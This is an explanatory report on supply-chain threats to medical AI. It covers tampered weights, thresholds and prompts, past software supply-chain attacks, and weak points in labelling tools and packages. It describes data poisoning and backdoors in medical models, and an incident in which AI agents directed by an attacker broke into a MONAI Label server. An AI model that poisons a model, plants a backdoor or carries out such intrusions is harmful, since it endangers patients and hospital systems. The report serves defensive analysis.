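# Supply-chain risks to medical AI from compromised software and malicious model updates

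## How medical AI is built, installed and updated

Medical AI is software that uses a model learned from data to help clinicians diagnose, monitor or treat patients. Most of it analyzes medical images. A typical product checks each new scan for signs of a disease and moves suspicious cases up the radiologist's list. Hospitals rarely make any part of these products themselves. The training data, code and model come from a manufacturer and its suppliers, and new versions keep arriving after installation. A product's supply chain is everyone and everything that contributes to it before it reaches the user. A supply-chain attack alters the product somewhere along this chain, so the hospital receives the altered version by the normal route and has no obvious reason to distrust it.

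The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, keeps a public list of the AI-enabled devices it has authorized for sale. Mesko (2026), in *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*, counted 1,614 entries in September 2026, up from 1,451 a year earlier. About three in four (1,230) are in radiology, and cardiology is second with 154. The true total is probably higher because the newest decision on the list dates from June 29, 2026, according to IntuitionLabs. The FDA also cautions that the list is not comprehensive, since it identifies devices by AI-related terms in their public summaries. About 80 to 90 more devices join the list every quarter, according to Innolitics' *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos*.

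### From training data to the first update

A typical medical AI product might be a program that looks for bleeding in CT scans of the head. Its manufacturer would train the model on tens of thousands of old scans from several hospitals, each labeled "bleed" or "no bleed" by a radiologist or by a program that extracted the label from the written report. Anyone who handles the scans or the labels can influence what the model learns. Altering training data to make the resulting model misbehave is called data poisoning.

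Few manufacturers train a model from scratch. They usually download a pretrained model, which another company or a university has trained on a large general collection of images, and fine-tune it, meaning they train it further on the head scans. A large pretrained model that many developers fine-tune is called a foundation model. The download consists mainly of weights, the numbers that the model learned in training and that determine its outputs. There are millions or billions of them, and nobody can tell by reading them what the model will do with a given scan.

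The weights need a program to open the scan file, scale the image, run the model and send on the result. Much of that program consists of open-source packages, which are code that volunteers and companies publish for anyone to use. These packages depend on other packages, so a manufacturer may ship code from hundreds of people it has never dealt with. Many manufacturers' devices contain the same components. FDA's *Cybersecurity*, a running list of the agency's alerts, includes warnings from 2021 and 2022 about Log4j, a logging library; QNX, an operating system; and Axeda, a remote-support tool found in numerous devices from several manufacturers. An intruder who exploited the Axeda flaws could have taken full control of the computer that runs the device. These weaknesses were accidental, and the FDA knew of no patients harmed by them and no deliberate attacks on devices in clinical use.

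The code then goes to the build system, a set of automated computers that fetch the packages, compile the code, add the weights and settings, and pack everything into one installable file. The manufacturer digitally signs the file so that a hospital can check who issued it and that nobody has changed it since. An intruder in the build system can alter the product after the programmers have reviewed their code but before the manufacturer signs the file.

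The manufacturer needs FDA authorization to sell the product in the United States. Nearly all AI devices, 1,553 of the 1,614 in Mesko's count, went through the 510(k) process, in which the manufacturer argues that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The FDA reviews documents and test results that the manufacturer supplies, which are seldom based on trials in patients. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, could link only 34 of the devices cleared by early December 2025 to a registered prospective trial. Only three had a study of outcomes such as deaths or readmissions. As a result, a hospital that suspects a product has become worse, through tampering or otherwise, often has little published evidence of how well it worked to begin with.

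At the hospital, technicians connect the product to the image archive. The scanner sends each head scan to the archive, the archive forwards a copy to the AI, and the AI returns a flag to the radiologist's worklist. The customer often does part of this work. Hallajiyan, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *SAMD*, point out that the equipment feeding a medical AI comes from many vendors and that the patients or health care providers who connect it lack security expertise. A manufacturer therefore cannot fully predict what its product will be connected to when designing it.

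The first update comes some months later. Suppose the product has been missing small bleeds on images from a new type of scanner. The manufacturer collects such images, trains the model further, adjusts the settings and builds version 1.1. It sends this version out through the update channel, which consists of the servers, networks, keys and programs that carry new versions to the installed product. If the FDA authorized a predetermined change control plan along with the original device, the manufacturer can make the changes listed in the plan without a new submission, according to Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*. The update repeats every stage that shaped version 1.0, with new data, newer packages and another build.

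### What an update can change

People tend to picture an update as new program code. In medical AI the code may be the part that changes least. An update can replace any of these:

- The program code, which reads scans, runs the model and reports results.
- The weights. Retraining usually replaces the whole file, even when the intended improvement is small.
- The decision threshold, the score above which the product calls a scan suspicious.
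- Image preprocessing, the steps that prepare a scan for the model. CT scanners record density on a numerical scale, on which grey matter in the brain measures about 40 and fresh blood roughly 60 to 80. Software commonly cuts off everything outside a chosen range before the model sees the image. If an update lowered the upper limit from 80 to 40, blood and grey matter would reach the model as nearly the same shade.
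- Prompts, the written instructions that steer a language model. An added line telling the model to mention only findings it is certain of would remove the doubtful ones from every draft report. Products of this type have other adjustable parts too: Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) lists retrieval strategies (how the product looks up reference material) and guardrails (filters on what it may output).

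The threshold is the simplest to demonstrate. The model gives each scan a score *s* between 0 and 1, and the program flags the scan if *s* is at least the threshold *t*. The example below applies a threshold of 0.50 and then 0.75 to five invented patients.

| Patient | Bleeding? | Score | *t* = 0.50 | *t* = 0.75 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Yes | 0.94 | Flag | Flag |
| B | Yes | 0.71 | Flag | No flag |
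| C | Yes | 0.58 | Flag | No flag |
| D | No | 0.55 | Flag | No flag |
| E | No | 0.12 | No flag | No flag |

At a threshold of 0.50, the product catches all three patients with bleeding, so its sensitivity, the share of patients with the disease whom it correctly identifies, is 100%. At 0.75 it catches one of the three, and sensitivity falls to 33%. The code, the weights and every patient's score are the same, and only one number in a settings file has changed. A hospital that compared only the program and the weights with known good copies would find nothing wrong. Its radiologists might welcome the change at first, because it also removes the false alarm for patient D.

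The amount of harm depends on what the product does. If it only sorts the worklist, a radiologist still reads the scans of patients B and C, but later than they should. If it reports a diagnosis directly, both patients' results change from positive to negative.

### Who can change the model, and whether the hospital would know

If the software runs on the hospital's own server, hospital staff can inspect its files. Each new version arrives as a file that somebody installs, and the version number changes. The IT department can keep the old copy, test the new one on past cases first, and later compare the installed version with the one the manufacturer issued. But vendors often keep a remote connection for maintenance, which their engineers, or anyone who steals their access, can also use to change the model. An intruder already inside the hospital's network, which the FDA expects the hospital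 to secure, may also be able to reach the files. The hospital can detect a change if somebody checks for it, but finding out how the change affects patients is much harder.

With a vendor's cloud service, the hospital sends its scans out and gets results back. The model runs on servers that the vendor controls, usually rented from a large cloud company, and the vendor's engineers can replace it for every customer at once. The hospital has no file to inspect and learns of a new version only from the vendor, through release notes or a version number attached to each result. If an attacker replaced the model without the vendor's knowledge, that number could stay the same. Almost the only independent check the hospital can make is to resend a fixed set of old scans periodically and see whether the results have changed. Central control also makes repair faster, because the vendor can withdraw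 a bad version everywhere at once, while a bad on-site copy stays in place until the hospital acts.

Other products send the scan, or text about the patient, to a foundation model that a different company operates and can change without touching the medical product. FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, an August 2026 discussion paper that sets no policy, raises this problem. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reported from the paper that changes to such a model may start with its developer rather than the device manufacturer. These changes can affect much more than accuracy. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) lists refusal behaviour, content policies, output formatting and version control among the things an outside model may influence. A model that began to decline certain medical questions,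 or returned its answer in a different layout, could break a product whose own code had not changed.

Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA holds the device manufacturer responsible for evaluating the finished device. It also reports that the agency asked for suggestions on how manufacturers could detect and respond to outside model updates, with contracts and technical controls as examples. This request suggests there is no settled method. A hospital would usually learn of an update only if the manufacturer noticed it and passed the news on. Manufacturers can reduce the risk of unnoticed updates by requesting a fixed, dated version of the model where the developer offers one. They can also run their own copy of a model with downloadable weights, so that they don't rely on an outside operator.

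For authorized devices in the United States, this dependence on an outside generative model is still mostly in the future. Mesko found that as of September 2026 the FDA had authorized no device that uses generative AI or a large language model. Hospitals may encounter this dependence sooner in other software. Covington notes that the FDA acknowledges health care is adopting generative AI for many purposes, some or all of which may fall outside the agency's oversight of devices.

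### How many hospitals one vendor serves

Aidoc, an Israeli company founded in 2016, sells software that flags urgent findings on scans. In an April 2026 press release carried by Goldman Sachs (2026), whose growth fund had just led an investment in the company, Aidoc said it reached nearly 2,000 hospitals and more than 60 million patient cases a year, or over 160,000 a day. By November it was claiming fewer hospitals, over 1,600 worldwide, and more than 150 health systems in the United States, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Israeli medical AI firm Aidoc makes TIME's Best Inventions of 2026*. Both hospital counts come from Aidoc and the difference is unexplained, so the safest estimate is between 1,600 and 2,000.

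Aidoc's customer count is the maximum number of customers one bad update could reach, since they don't all run the same product or version. But the technology is bringing the actual number closer to that maximum. Aidoc's newer products are built on its own foundation model, CARE, which lets the company add conditions without developing a separate model for each. As a result, one set of weights can affect the flags for many diseases.

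*Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical attack on a vendor of medical foundation models and estimates that it could reach 50 to 200 institutions at once. That range is not based on a documented incident, but it does not look too high compared with Aidoc's customer numbers.

### Tampering, accidents and drift

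Tampering is a deliberate, unauthorized change to a product's data, code, weights or settings, or to the channel that delivers them. An accidental error, such as packing the wrong weights or swapping two labels in the training data, can leave a hospital with exactly the same faulty file. Performance drift requires no change to the product. A model may become less suited to a hospital's images after the hospital buys a new scanner or its patients grow older on average. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) observes that generative products may change continuously or drift without any discrete modification, which makes drift harder to distinguish from a product change. Under the FDA's quality rules, a design change is what triggers fresh verification. To a manufacturer that rents its model, an unannounced update by the model's developer would look much like drift.

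In the radiology department, all of these look the same at first, because in each case the product misses more bleeds than it used to. Telling them apart requires establishing whether the product changed and then whether anyone intended the harm. A match between the installed file and the manufacturer's release rules out a change made after release, but it doesn't rule out poisoned training data, since the two files would still match.

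An attacker can also leave the model unchanged and feed it false input, such as an altered image of a single patient. Hallajiyan and colleagues describe a diabetes system in which a glucose meter sends readings to a phone, which passes them to a cloud model that predicts the insulin dose. Someone who alters the readings on their way to the phone makes the model predict the wrong dose, even though the model itself is sound. This kind of attack affects only patients whose data the attacker can alter. Abtahi and colleagues explain that poisoning puts a false association into the model's weights during training, so the errors look like ordinary outputs wherever that model is used. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only under conditions the attacker has chosen. It can combine both methods if the attacker alters the model once, at the supplier, and later triggers the behaviour with a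 small mark in a particular image.

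## Past attacks through software suppliers and update systems

The best-documented supply-chain attacks hit ordinary software rather than medical AI. Of the cases below, SolarWinds, NotPetya and XZ Utils were attacks. Two others involve weaknesses in medical devices. Researchers showed that they could abuse the way Medtronic updated a machine that adjusts pacemakers, and investigators found hidden functions in a patient monitor made by Contec. There is no sign that anyone used either weakness to harm patients. The last case, CrowdStrike's faulty update of July 2024, was an accident, but it is the closest match to an update that changes only a model's weights.

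### SolarWinds (2020)

SolarWinds is a Texas company whose Orion software lets large organizations monitor and manage their computer networks. Intruders had entered the company's network by January 2019, according to *Federal Response to SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Incidents* (2022), a report by the US Congress's audit agency, GAO. The US government later identified them as Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service. In October 2019 they tested whether they could add code to Orion. In February 2020 they began adding a backdoor, and customers could download the affected updates from late March to early June.

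The intruders did this by putting a program on the build server that waited for a build of Orion to start. SolarWinds found that they had never changed the stored source code. CrowdStrike's *SUNSPOT*, an analysis of the program, describes how it replaced one source file with an altered copy before the compiler read it, then restored the original when the build ended. Anyone who reviewed the source code before or after the build would have found nothing wrong. The program replaced the file only if the original exactly matched the version the intruders expected, since a mismatch could have broken the build and led the developers to investigate.

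SolarWinds then signed the finished product as usual. The malicious file carried the company's legitimate signature, according to *Advanced Persistent Threat Compromise of Government Agencies* (2020), an alert from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. A customer who checked the signature would have found it valid.

Up to 18,000 customers downloaded an affected version of SolarWinds' software, but the company estimates that the intruders hacked fewer than 100 of them. Some customers never installed the download, and others ran it on a server without internet access, where the backdoor could not contact the intruders. Elsewhere, the backdoor sent back information about the network, and the intruders decided whether to go further. They chose targets with intelligence value, including nine federal agencies. GAO notes that although the purpose was espionage, the same access would have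 allowed far more destructive operations.

The backdoor was hard to catch in a test because it did nothing for about two weeks after installation. It also shut down if it detected signs that it was running in a laboratory, according to an analysis by the security company FireEye that CISA cites. FireEye was one of the victims, and it found the backdoor by investigating a minor alert. Mandia (2021), in *Prepared Statement of Kevin Mandia, CEO of FireEye, Inc*, told Congress that the alert, in late November 2020, showed that an employee's account had registered a second phone to receive login codes. This is common when a popular new phone comes out, but FireEye checked with the employee, who had not registered one.

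More than 100 FireEye staff worked on the investigation that followed. After exhausting nearly every other lead, they took apart the SolarWinds software. According to WGBH's *How a Cybersecurity Firm Uncovered the Massive Computer Hack* (2020), they turned 14 gigabytes of data and over 4,000 executable files back into millions of lines of readable code. FireEye told SolarWinds on December 12, about eight and a half months after the first affected update came out. Mandia said that the other victims did not know they had been compromised until law enforcement or a business partner told them.

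### NotPetya (2017)

M.E.Doc is an accounting program that many companies in Ukraine use. *Analysis of TeleBots' cunning backdoor* (2017), by the security company ESET, found a backdoor in at least three M.E.Doc updates, released on April 14, May 15 and June 22, 2017. ESET thought it very unlikely that the attackers could have built the backdoor without access to M.E.Doc's source code. Several updates in between did not contain the backdoor, which led SecurityWeek to conclude that M.E.Doc's developer did not know about the compromise.

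Customers' computers accepted the malicious updates because they came from the genuine update server. It is less clear whether the updates also had to pass a signature check. CNCF's *NotPetya*, an entry in an open-source software foundation's catalogue of supply-chain attacks, says only that the attackers "seem" to have controlled the update servers and the signing keys.

In May, the attackers used the backdoor to spread ransomware called XData. On June 27, about ten weeks after the first bad update, they used it to release NotPetya, which spread by itself between computers and made their contents unusable. This attack was obvious because the victims' computers stopped working. ESET published its account of the backdoor a week later.

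NotPetya spread far beyond M.E.Doc's customers. NetSec.news puts the worldwide damage at more than $10 billion and lists the drug maker Merck among the victims. Merck had to halt some production and borrowed doses of its HPV vaccine from a US government stockpile to meet demand. Nuance, whose products turn doctors' dictation into medical records, lost transcription services that hospitals relied on. It estimated that the attack cost it about $68 million in revenue that year, mostly from health care customers.

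Among US hospitals, the malware most directly affected Heritage Valley Health System in Pennsylvania. It disrupted computers at the system's two hospitals, 60 offices and 18 satellite facilities, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Russian hackers charged in 2017 malware attack against Pennsylvania health system*. Staff could not access patient histories, laboratory records or examination files for about a week, The Washington Times (2020) reported, citing the indictment of six Russian military intelligence officers. The Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* puts the combined losses of Heritage Valley, the delivery company TNT Express and a large US drug manufacturer at nearly $1 billion.

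Heritage Valley later sued Nuance, alleging that the malware had entered through a trusted network connection between them. A court dismissed the suit. If the allegation is right, an attack on M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian accounting program, reached American hospitals through their dictation supplier. Hospitals would have had no reason to examine M.E.Doc, even if they had carefully examined every product they bought.

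### XZ Utils (2024)

XZ Utils is a set of free file-compression tools included in most versions of the Linux operating system. For years a single volunteer maintained it. In 2021 somebody using the name Jia Tan began contributing useful improvements, and over the next two years gained enough trust to become a co-maintainer who could publish new releases. During that time, other accounts, which may have belonged to the same people, pressed the overworked volunteer to accept help. Nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan was.

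In February 2024, Jia Tan released version 5.6.0 of XZ Utils, which contained a backdoor. Most of the malicious code was hidden in compressed files that looked like test data. A script included in the packaged release, but not in the public source code, extracted the code during the build. On certain Linux systems, the backdoor would have let someone with a particular private key run commands through SSH, the standard program for logging in to a server remotely. Outside testers could not have triggered it without that key.

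A recognized maintainer made and signed the XZ Utils release, so the attack involved no forged file or stolen password. Several Linux projects then added the release to their test editions. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, was measuring database speed on one of these editions when he noticed that logins took about half a second longer than they should and used too much processor time. He traced the delay to XZ Utils and published his findings on March 29, 2024, five weeks after the release.

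The compromised version had not yet reached most of the stable Linux editions that companies run on their servers, and no victims are known. The Linux projects went back to an older version. But the backdoor was discovered only because it caused a half-second delay and one person was curious enough to investigate. A more efficient backdoor might well have spread to a large share of the world's Linux servers, including those that run medical AI.

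### Medtronic's pacemaker programmers (2018)

Clinicians use CareLink programmers, which are portable computers, to check and adjust implanted pacemakers and defibrillators. About 34,000 of these programmers could download their own software updates from Medtronic over the internet. The downloads were supposed to go through a virtual private network, an encrypted connection closed to outsiders, but the programmers did not check that they were still using it before fetching an update.

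In August 2018, security researchers Billy Rios and Jonathan Butts showed that they could load their own software onto a Medtronic programmer, a device used to adjust implants, and use it to change the treatment an implant delivered. They had reported the problem to Medtronic about a year and a half earlier and complained that the company was slow to act. That October, Medtronic switched off internet updates for the programmers, and its staff began installing new versions from a USB drive.

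This was a laboratory demonstration. The programmers are on the FDA's list of alerts, as are the Axeda flaws, and the agency knows of no patients harmed through any of the listed vulnerabilities. The repair had a drawback, because a manufacturer that closes its update channel loses the fastest way to deliver genuine fixes, and someone has to visit every machine instead.

Most of the FDA's alerts concern devices that an attacker could stop or control, but one is more relevant to wrong diagnoses. In a June 2022 letter, the agency warned laboratories that a software vulnerability in several Illumina gene sequencers might put patients' results at risk.

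### Contec patient monitors (2025)

The Contec CMS8000, made by a Chinese company, is a bedside monitor that displays vital signs such as heartbeat, temperature and blood pressure. Another company sells it as the Epsimed MN-120. On January 30, 2025, the FDA warned of vulnerabilities in both, and CISA announced that it had found a backdoor in the monitor's firmware, the software built into the device.

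The monitor's firmware contained a fixed internet address that belonged to a university with no connection to the hospitals. Once online, the monitor sent patient data to this address. It could also download files from there and overwrite its own software with them. CISA thought this was very unlikely to be just a crude way of delivering updates, because the monitor neither checked the files for tampering nor tracked versions.

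Claroty, a company that specializes in the security of industrial and medical equipment, disagreed within days, calling the problem insecure design rather than a backdoor. It pointed out that the monitor's manual lists the address as the setting for a hospital's central monitoring station. In its view, Contec had carelessly used a public internet address where it should have used a private one, and the monitor was only trying to connect to a station inside the hospital.

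Claroty's explanation seems more likely, since someone planning to spy on patients would be unlikely to print the address in the manual. But the code would look the same either way, so it cannot confirm this. Both sides agreed that whoever controlled the address could receive patients' data and might be able to change what the monitor did. The advice to hospitals, regardless of Contec's intent, was therefore to disconnect the monitors from the network.

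Ordinary checks could not have caught this function because it was part of the genuine product. The FDA had authorized the monitor, hospitals had bought it in the normal way, and it had been on sale for years before CISA examined it.

### CrowdStrike (2024)

CrowdStrike makes Falcon, a security program that hospitals and many other organizations use to detect intruders on their computers. The company updates it in two ways. It tests each new version of the program with automated and manual tests, then releases it to its own staff, then to early adopters and finally to everyone else. Customers can choose to stay one or two versions behind. CrowdStrike also sends out small data files that describe suspicious behaviour for the program to look for. Its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) stresses that these files contain configuration data and no code.

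A program called the Content Validator checked each data file, and CrowdStrike then released it to customers without trying it on a small group first. The files did not go through the same internal tests and reviews as software updates, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*. A customer that deliberately ran an older version of Falcon still received the latest data files.

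CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the failure to a mismatch in how Falcon handled one type of data file. The definition of the format listed 21 fields, but Falcon supplied only 20 values to compare with them. This caused no crashes for months because every file had a wildcard, which matches any value, in the 21st field, so Falcon never had to look for the missing value. On July 19, 2024, a new file required a specific value in that field. Falcon tried to read a 21st value, went past the end of its list into memory it could not use, and crashed. Because Falcon runs in the core of Windows, the whole computer crashed too.

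Several checks could have caught the mistake, but none tested whether Falcon supplied all 21 values. The Content Validator assumed that it would. All 12 automated test cases had a wildcard in the last field. CrowdStrike had stress-tested this type of file in March with a sample that matched anything, and four real files had worked well in March and April. The company gave these earlier successes as one of its reasons for releasing the new files.

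CrowdStrike withdrew the faulty file after 78 minutes, but by then about 8.5 million Windows computers had crashed, by Microsoft's estimate. Withdrawing it did not fix those computers, and technicians had to repair many by hand. The number of computers online returned to 99% of its usual level after about ten days.

On the day of the CrowdStrike outage, the American Hospital Association reported in *CrowdStrike Technology Outage Causing Global Disruption, Including Impacts on Hospitals* (2024) that some members had noticed little or no effect, while others had to delay, divert or cancel procedures. It added that some hospitals were affected indirectly because local emergency call centers were down.

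A year after the CrowdStrike outage, researchers at the University of California San Diego estimated its effect on US hospitals in *JAMA Network Open*. They had measured from outside which of the hospitals' internet-connected services stopped responding. Fierce Healthcare's *CrowdStrike IT outage disrupted digital services at hundreds of hospitals, study estimates* reports that at least 759 hospitals had some disruption. Of the 1,098 services that failed, the researchers classed 239 as patient-facing, 169 as relevant to hospital operations and 58 as relevant to research. CrowdStrike rejected the study, objecting that the researchers had not confirmed its findings with the hospitals.

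The objection has some merit, since a service can go offline on a given day for other reasons. But an outside scan misses systems that work only within the hospital, so the true number could also be higher. The study counted interrupted services and did not measure how many patients were harmed.

### Why an update to weights resembles the CrowdStrike file

A file of weights is also data that an installed program reads, so an update to the head-scan model need not change any code. A simple automatic check, roughly like the Content Validator's, can confirm that the file has the right size and layout and loads without an error, but it doesn't test whether the model still finds bleeds.

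A manufacturer could easily treat such an update as minor, especially if previous ones went well. CrowdStrike avoided this mistake with the machine learning models in Falcon, which it shipped with the program, through full testing and a gradual release. The file that caused the outage went out by a faster route that CrowdStrike had reserved for simpler data.

Tests of medical AI can have the same kind of gap as CrowdStrike's 12 test cases. If a manufacturer's test set has no scans from a certain type of scanner, the model can fail on every image from that type and still pass. Adding more scans from the types already in the set wouldn't reveal the problem, just as a thirteenth test with a wildcard wouldn't have revealed CrowdStrike's.

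A model update with bad weights would be harder to notice than CrowdStrike's faulty file, which crashed millions of computers. The model would still return a result for every scan, at the normal speed and in the normal format, but some results would be wrong. If CrowdStrike's file had instead made Falcon miss one type of intrusion, the computers would have kept running, and the error might have gone unnoticed for months.

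CrowdStrike's remedies would also suit updates to model weights. The company now tests every new data file instead of relying on a test of the general type. It releases each file to successively larger groups of computers, pausing to collect data before each step, and lets customers decide when and where to install it. A diagnostic model would need much longer pauses, because a crash shows up within minutes but a missed bleed may become known only when the patient returns.

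### Which lessons apply to AI models

| Case | What failed | What the bad file got past | Reach | Discovery |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SolarWinds (2020) | Build system | Source code review and the vendor's digital signature | Up to 18,000 customers downloaded it; intruders hacked fewer than 100 | FireEye, after a suspicious phone registration; about 8½ months |
| NotPetya (2017) | Update server, and probably access to the source code | Customers' trust in the genuine server; possibly a signature check | Companies worldwide; over $10 billion in estimated damage | Computers stopped working; about 10 weeks after the first bad update |
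| XZ Utils (2024) | A trusted maintainer | The maintainer's own signature and the Linux projects' review | Mostly test editions of Linux; no known victims | An engineer noticed slow logins; 5 weeks |
| Medtronic CareLink (2018) | Missing check on the update connection | No bad file outside demonstrations | About 34,000 programmers exposed | Outside researchers; internet updates ended over 1½ years after their report |
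| Contec CMS8000 (2025) | Function built into the firmware, intent disputed | FDA authorization and normal purchasing | Number unclear; at least two brands | CISA's analysis, years after the monitor went on sale |
| CrowdStrike (2024, accident) | Testing and release of data files | The Content Validator | About 8.5 million computers; an estimated 759 or more US hospitals | Immediate crashes; withdrawn after 78 minutes |

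As with other software, a signature on an AI model's weights file would not reveal that an intruder had altered the weights before the manufacturer signed them, or that an employee authorized to publish releases had done so. The XZ Utils case also shows that malicious code can be hidden in a file that reviewers take for harmless data.

The methods that exposed these attacks work much less well on altered model weights. FireEye started from a suspicious login, and Freund from a half-second delay. Altered weights need not produce either clue, because they can do damage without any outside communication, and a model with changed numbers but the same structure takes practically the same time to run. FireEye could also confirm its suspicion by turning the SolarWinds files back into readable code. No tool can do the equivalent for weights, so an investigator has to run the model on many scans and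 study the results.

The SolarWinds intruders hacked only a small share of the company's customers, because they had to work on each victim individually and wanted secrets from only a few. Malicious model weights, by contrast, would cause errors for patients who met the attacker's criteria at every hospital that ran them, with no further effort from the attacker. The main limit on the harm would be how narrow those criteria were.

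SolarWinds now builds its software in three separate environments and compares the results, so an intruder would have to break into all three to go undetected. Comparing builds works for code and for packaging finished weights into a product. It works less well for training, because two untampered training runs on the same data often produce slightly different weights.

Removing the bad file may be the only step that is easier with AI. SolarWinds customers had to worry about what else the intruders had done inside their networks, and GAO warned that the intruders might still have hidden access to some of them. Weights that contain only numbers cannot steal passwords or install other programs, although some model file formats can also carry code. If only the weights have changed, the hospital can restore an earlier version it trusts. It then has to find the patients whose scans the bad version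 misread, which SolarWinds victims did not have to do.

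## Weak points in the tools and files used to build medical AI

The SolarWinds intruders had to work inside the company's build system. An attacker who wants to change a medical AI model can start outside the manufacturer's build system, with the program that researchers use to label scans, the open-source packages that train the model, or the pretrained weights that the manufacturer downloads. Attackers have broken into tools of each kind. Most wanted passwords, access keys or control of a computer, and none is known to have altered a medical model, although several had enough access to do so.

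### MONAI Label (2026)

MONAI Label is a free program for marking findings, such as bleeds, on medical scans. It runs on a server that stores the scans. A model suggests an outline, a radiologist corrects it, and the server can then train the model on the corrected labels. Jack (2026) writes in *MONAI Label CVE-2026-133968*, a post on a security company's blog, that research groups often set up such servers themselves, outside the central IT department's routine for installing security fixes.

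The program had a serious flaw in how it stored uploads. It let the sender name each scan and used that name to decide where to write the file, without checking that the location was inside the folder for scans. A specially constructed name could therefore put a file elsewhere on the server. The program required no login by default, and even with login turned on, an ordinary annotator's account was enough to exploit the flaw. The project's documentation warned users not to expose the server to the internet.

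Amazon discovered the attack because the attacker had left a server unprotected too. On September 10, 2026, its researchers found that anyone on the internet could access the attacker's copy of Cairn, an open-source program that coordinates teams of AI agents. It held the operator's instructions and a record of the agents' work, according to Bot Mutiny's *Amazon* (2026). The operator had given the agents a list of addresses at universities in East Asia, outside mainland China. The operator told them to "obtain shell access", the ability to run commands on a machine, and they chose the steps themselves.

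The campaign began on September 8 and lasted about 48 hours. Much of it failed. The agents spent 16 hours and 148 actions on one university's database without getting in. On another server, they tried over 30,000 username and password combinations over more than six hours, and none worked. But on the MONAI Label server, they went from mapping the program's functions to writing files in about 11 minutes.

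*SecBlog Weekly 013* (Reed, 2026) points out that the agents took full control of the server in a later session, not as quickly as some headlines suggested. Amazon's security chief explained that the agents first planted a file that runs whenever Python, the programming language MONAI Label uses, starts, and then used the server's own training feature to start Python (quoted in The Hacker News, *Hackers Exploit N-able MailAssure Flaw While AI Agents Exploit MONAI Label Zero-Day*, 2026). The operator later gave the agents a route into a second university's network, which ran the same software. Amazon only inferred that they broke in, but *Amazon says Chinese hackers used Cairn AI tool to discover apparent zero-day* (Greig, 2026) reports the break-in as a fact.

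Amazon has moderate confidence that the operator was linked to China, but did not name a group or government. It based this assessment on instructions written in Simplified Chinese, a clock set to Chinese time and the choice of targets. Reed objects that an attacker can easily fake the first two, which leaves the targets as the best evidence.

Amazon did not name the medical program either. Reed inferred that it was MONAI Label because the developers' security advisory credits Amazon's cloud division with reporting a matching flaw. The inference is almost certainly right. Intruder's *CVE-2026-133968* (2026) reproduces the public record of the flaw, which dates the start of the attacks to September 2026.

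Reports disagreed about whether users could install a fix, mainly because the answer changed within a few days:

- On October 19, the developers corrected the public source code but released no new version.
- On November 18, they published their advisory, which still listed no fixed version. The Hacker News' *Attackers' AI Agents Found a Zero-Day in Medical-Imaging Software* (2026) was therefore right to report on November 21 that there was nothing to install.
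- On November 22, they released version 0.8.6, which fixed the flaw.
- On November 23, CISA added the flaw to its list of those that attackers are known to use. US federal agencies had three days to deal with it.
- On November 25, version 0.8.8 closed two more critical flaws, so 0.8.6 is no longer enough.

For almost five weeks, anyone who read the corrected source code could have worked out what was wrong with the version everybody was still running.

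Nobody has reported that the agents changed any labels or models. The published accounts describe them trying to take control of the server and then reach other machines. But Amazon declined to name the universities, so outsiders cannot ask whether anyone compared the labels with clean copies. With full control of the server, an intruder could have redrawn the radiologists' outlines, replaced the model or edited the training program. The next model trained on altered labels would learn to make mistakes even if its code were unchanged.

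This attack on a university's labelling server could lead to a wrong diagnosis only if the university passed the altered labels or model on to a manufacturer and the manufacturer's own tests missed the problem. This is plausible, since manufacturers do build on university models and data. Installing 0.8.8 would not remove the risk for a group whose server was already exposed, because the new version leaves any altered labels in place. The group would need to compare its labels with a backup from before the attack.

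Label Studio, a tool for labelling many kinds of data, has had the same type of weakness as MONAI Label. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Label-Studio-Sdk package* describes a 2025 flaw that gave unauthorized access to files outside the intended folder when a user exported labels.

### Packages that steal credentials

A developer who installs a package runs its author's code, usually with the developer's access rights. Python developers get most packages from PyPI, a public site where anyone can upload them. A malicious package installed on a manufacturer's build system might give an attacker access to the training data, the model weights and the passwords for publishing the next release.

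An early attack of this kind on an AI package hit PyTorch, the open-source software that many medical imaging models, including MONAI's, run on. PyTorch's experimental daily version depended on a package called torchtriton, which the project kept on its own server. In December 2022, somebody uploaded a malicious package with the same name to PyPI. The installer gave PyPI priority, so for five days people who installed the daily version got the malicious package instead. It sent out login keys and up to 1,000 files from the user's home folder. PyTorch's stable version was unaffected.

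The attacker wanted files, or perhaps only to show that the attack was possible, since the person who controlled the receiving address claimed it was security research. But the same code was running inside the program that trained people's models, so it could have altered the weights as PyTorch saved them.

In March 2026, attackers carried out an attack through Trivy, a free scanner made by Aqua Security that checks software for known vulnerabilities. Many projects run it automatically on every build. An intruder had stolen credentials from the Trivy project in late February. Aqua replaced them, but not all at once, and later concluded that the attacker had used this gap to keep access.

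On March 19, the attacker published a malicious version of Trivy. The attacker also redirected nearly all the version labels of the add-on that runs Trivy in automated builds on GitHub, a site where developers store and build code, to malicious code. A project that had used the same trusted version for months then received the attacker's code. The code collected passwords and keys from the build system and then ran the normal scan, so the build appeared to have worked. Projects that identified the add-on by the fingerprint of its exact contents, instead of a version label, did not get the altered code.

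LiteLLM, a package that lets programs send requests to many companies' language models through a single interface, used Trivy. On March 24, two malicious versions of LiteLLM appeared on PyPI. Its developers said they believed the attackers had obtained the publishing credentials through Trivy. As with SolarWinds, the malicious code had never been in the source code repository.

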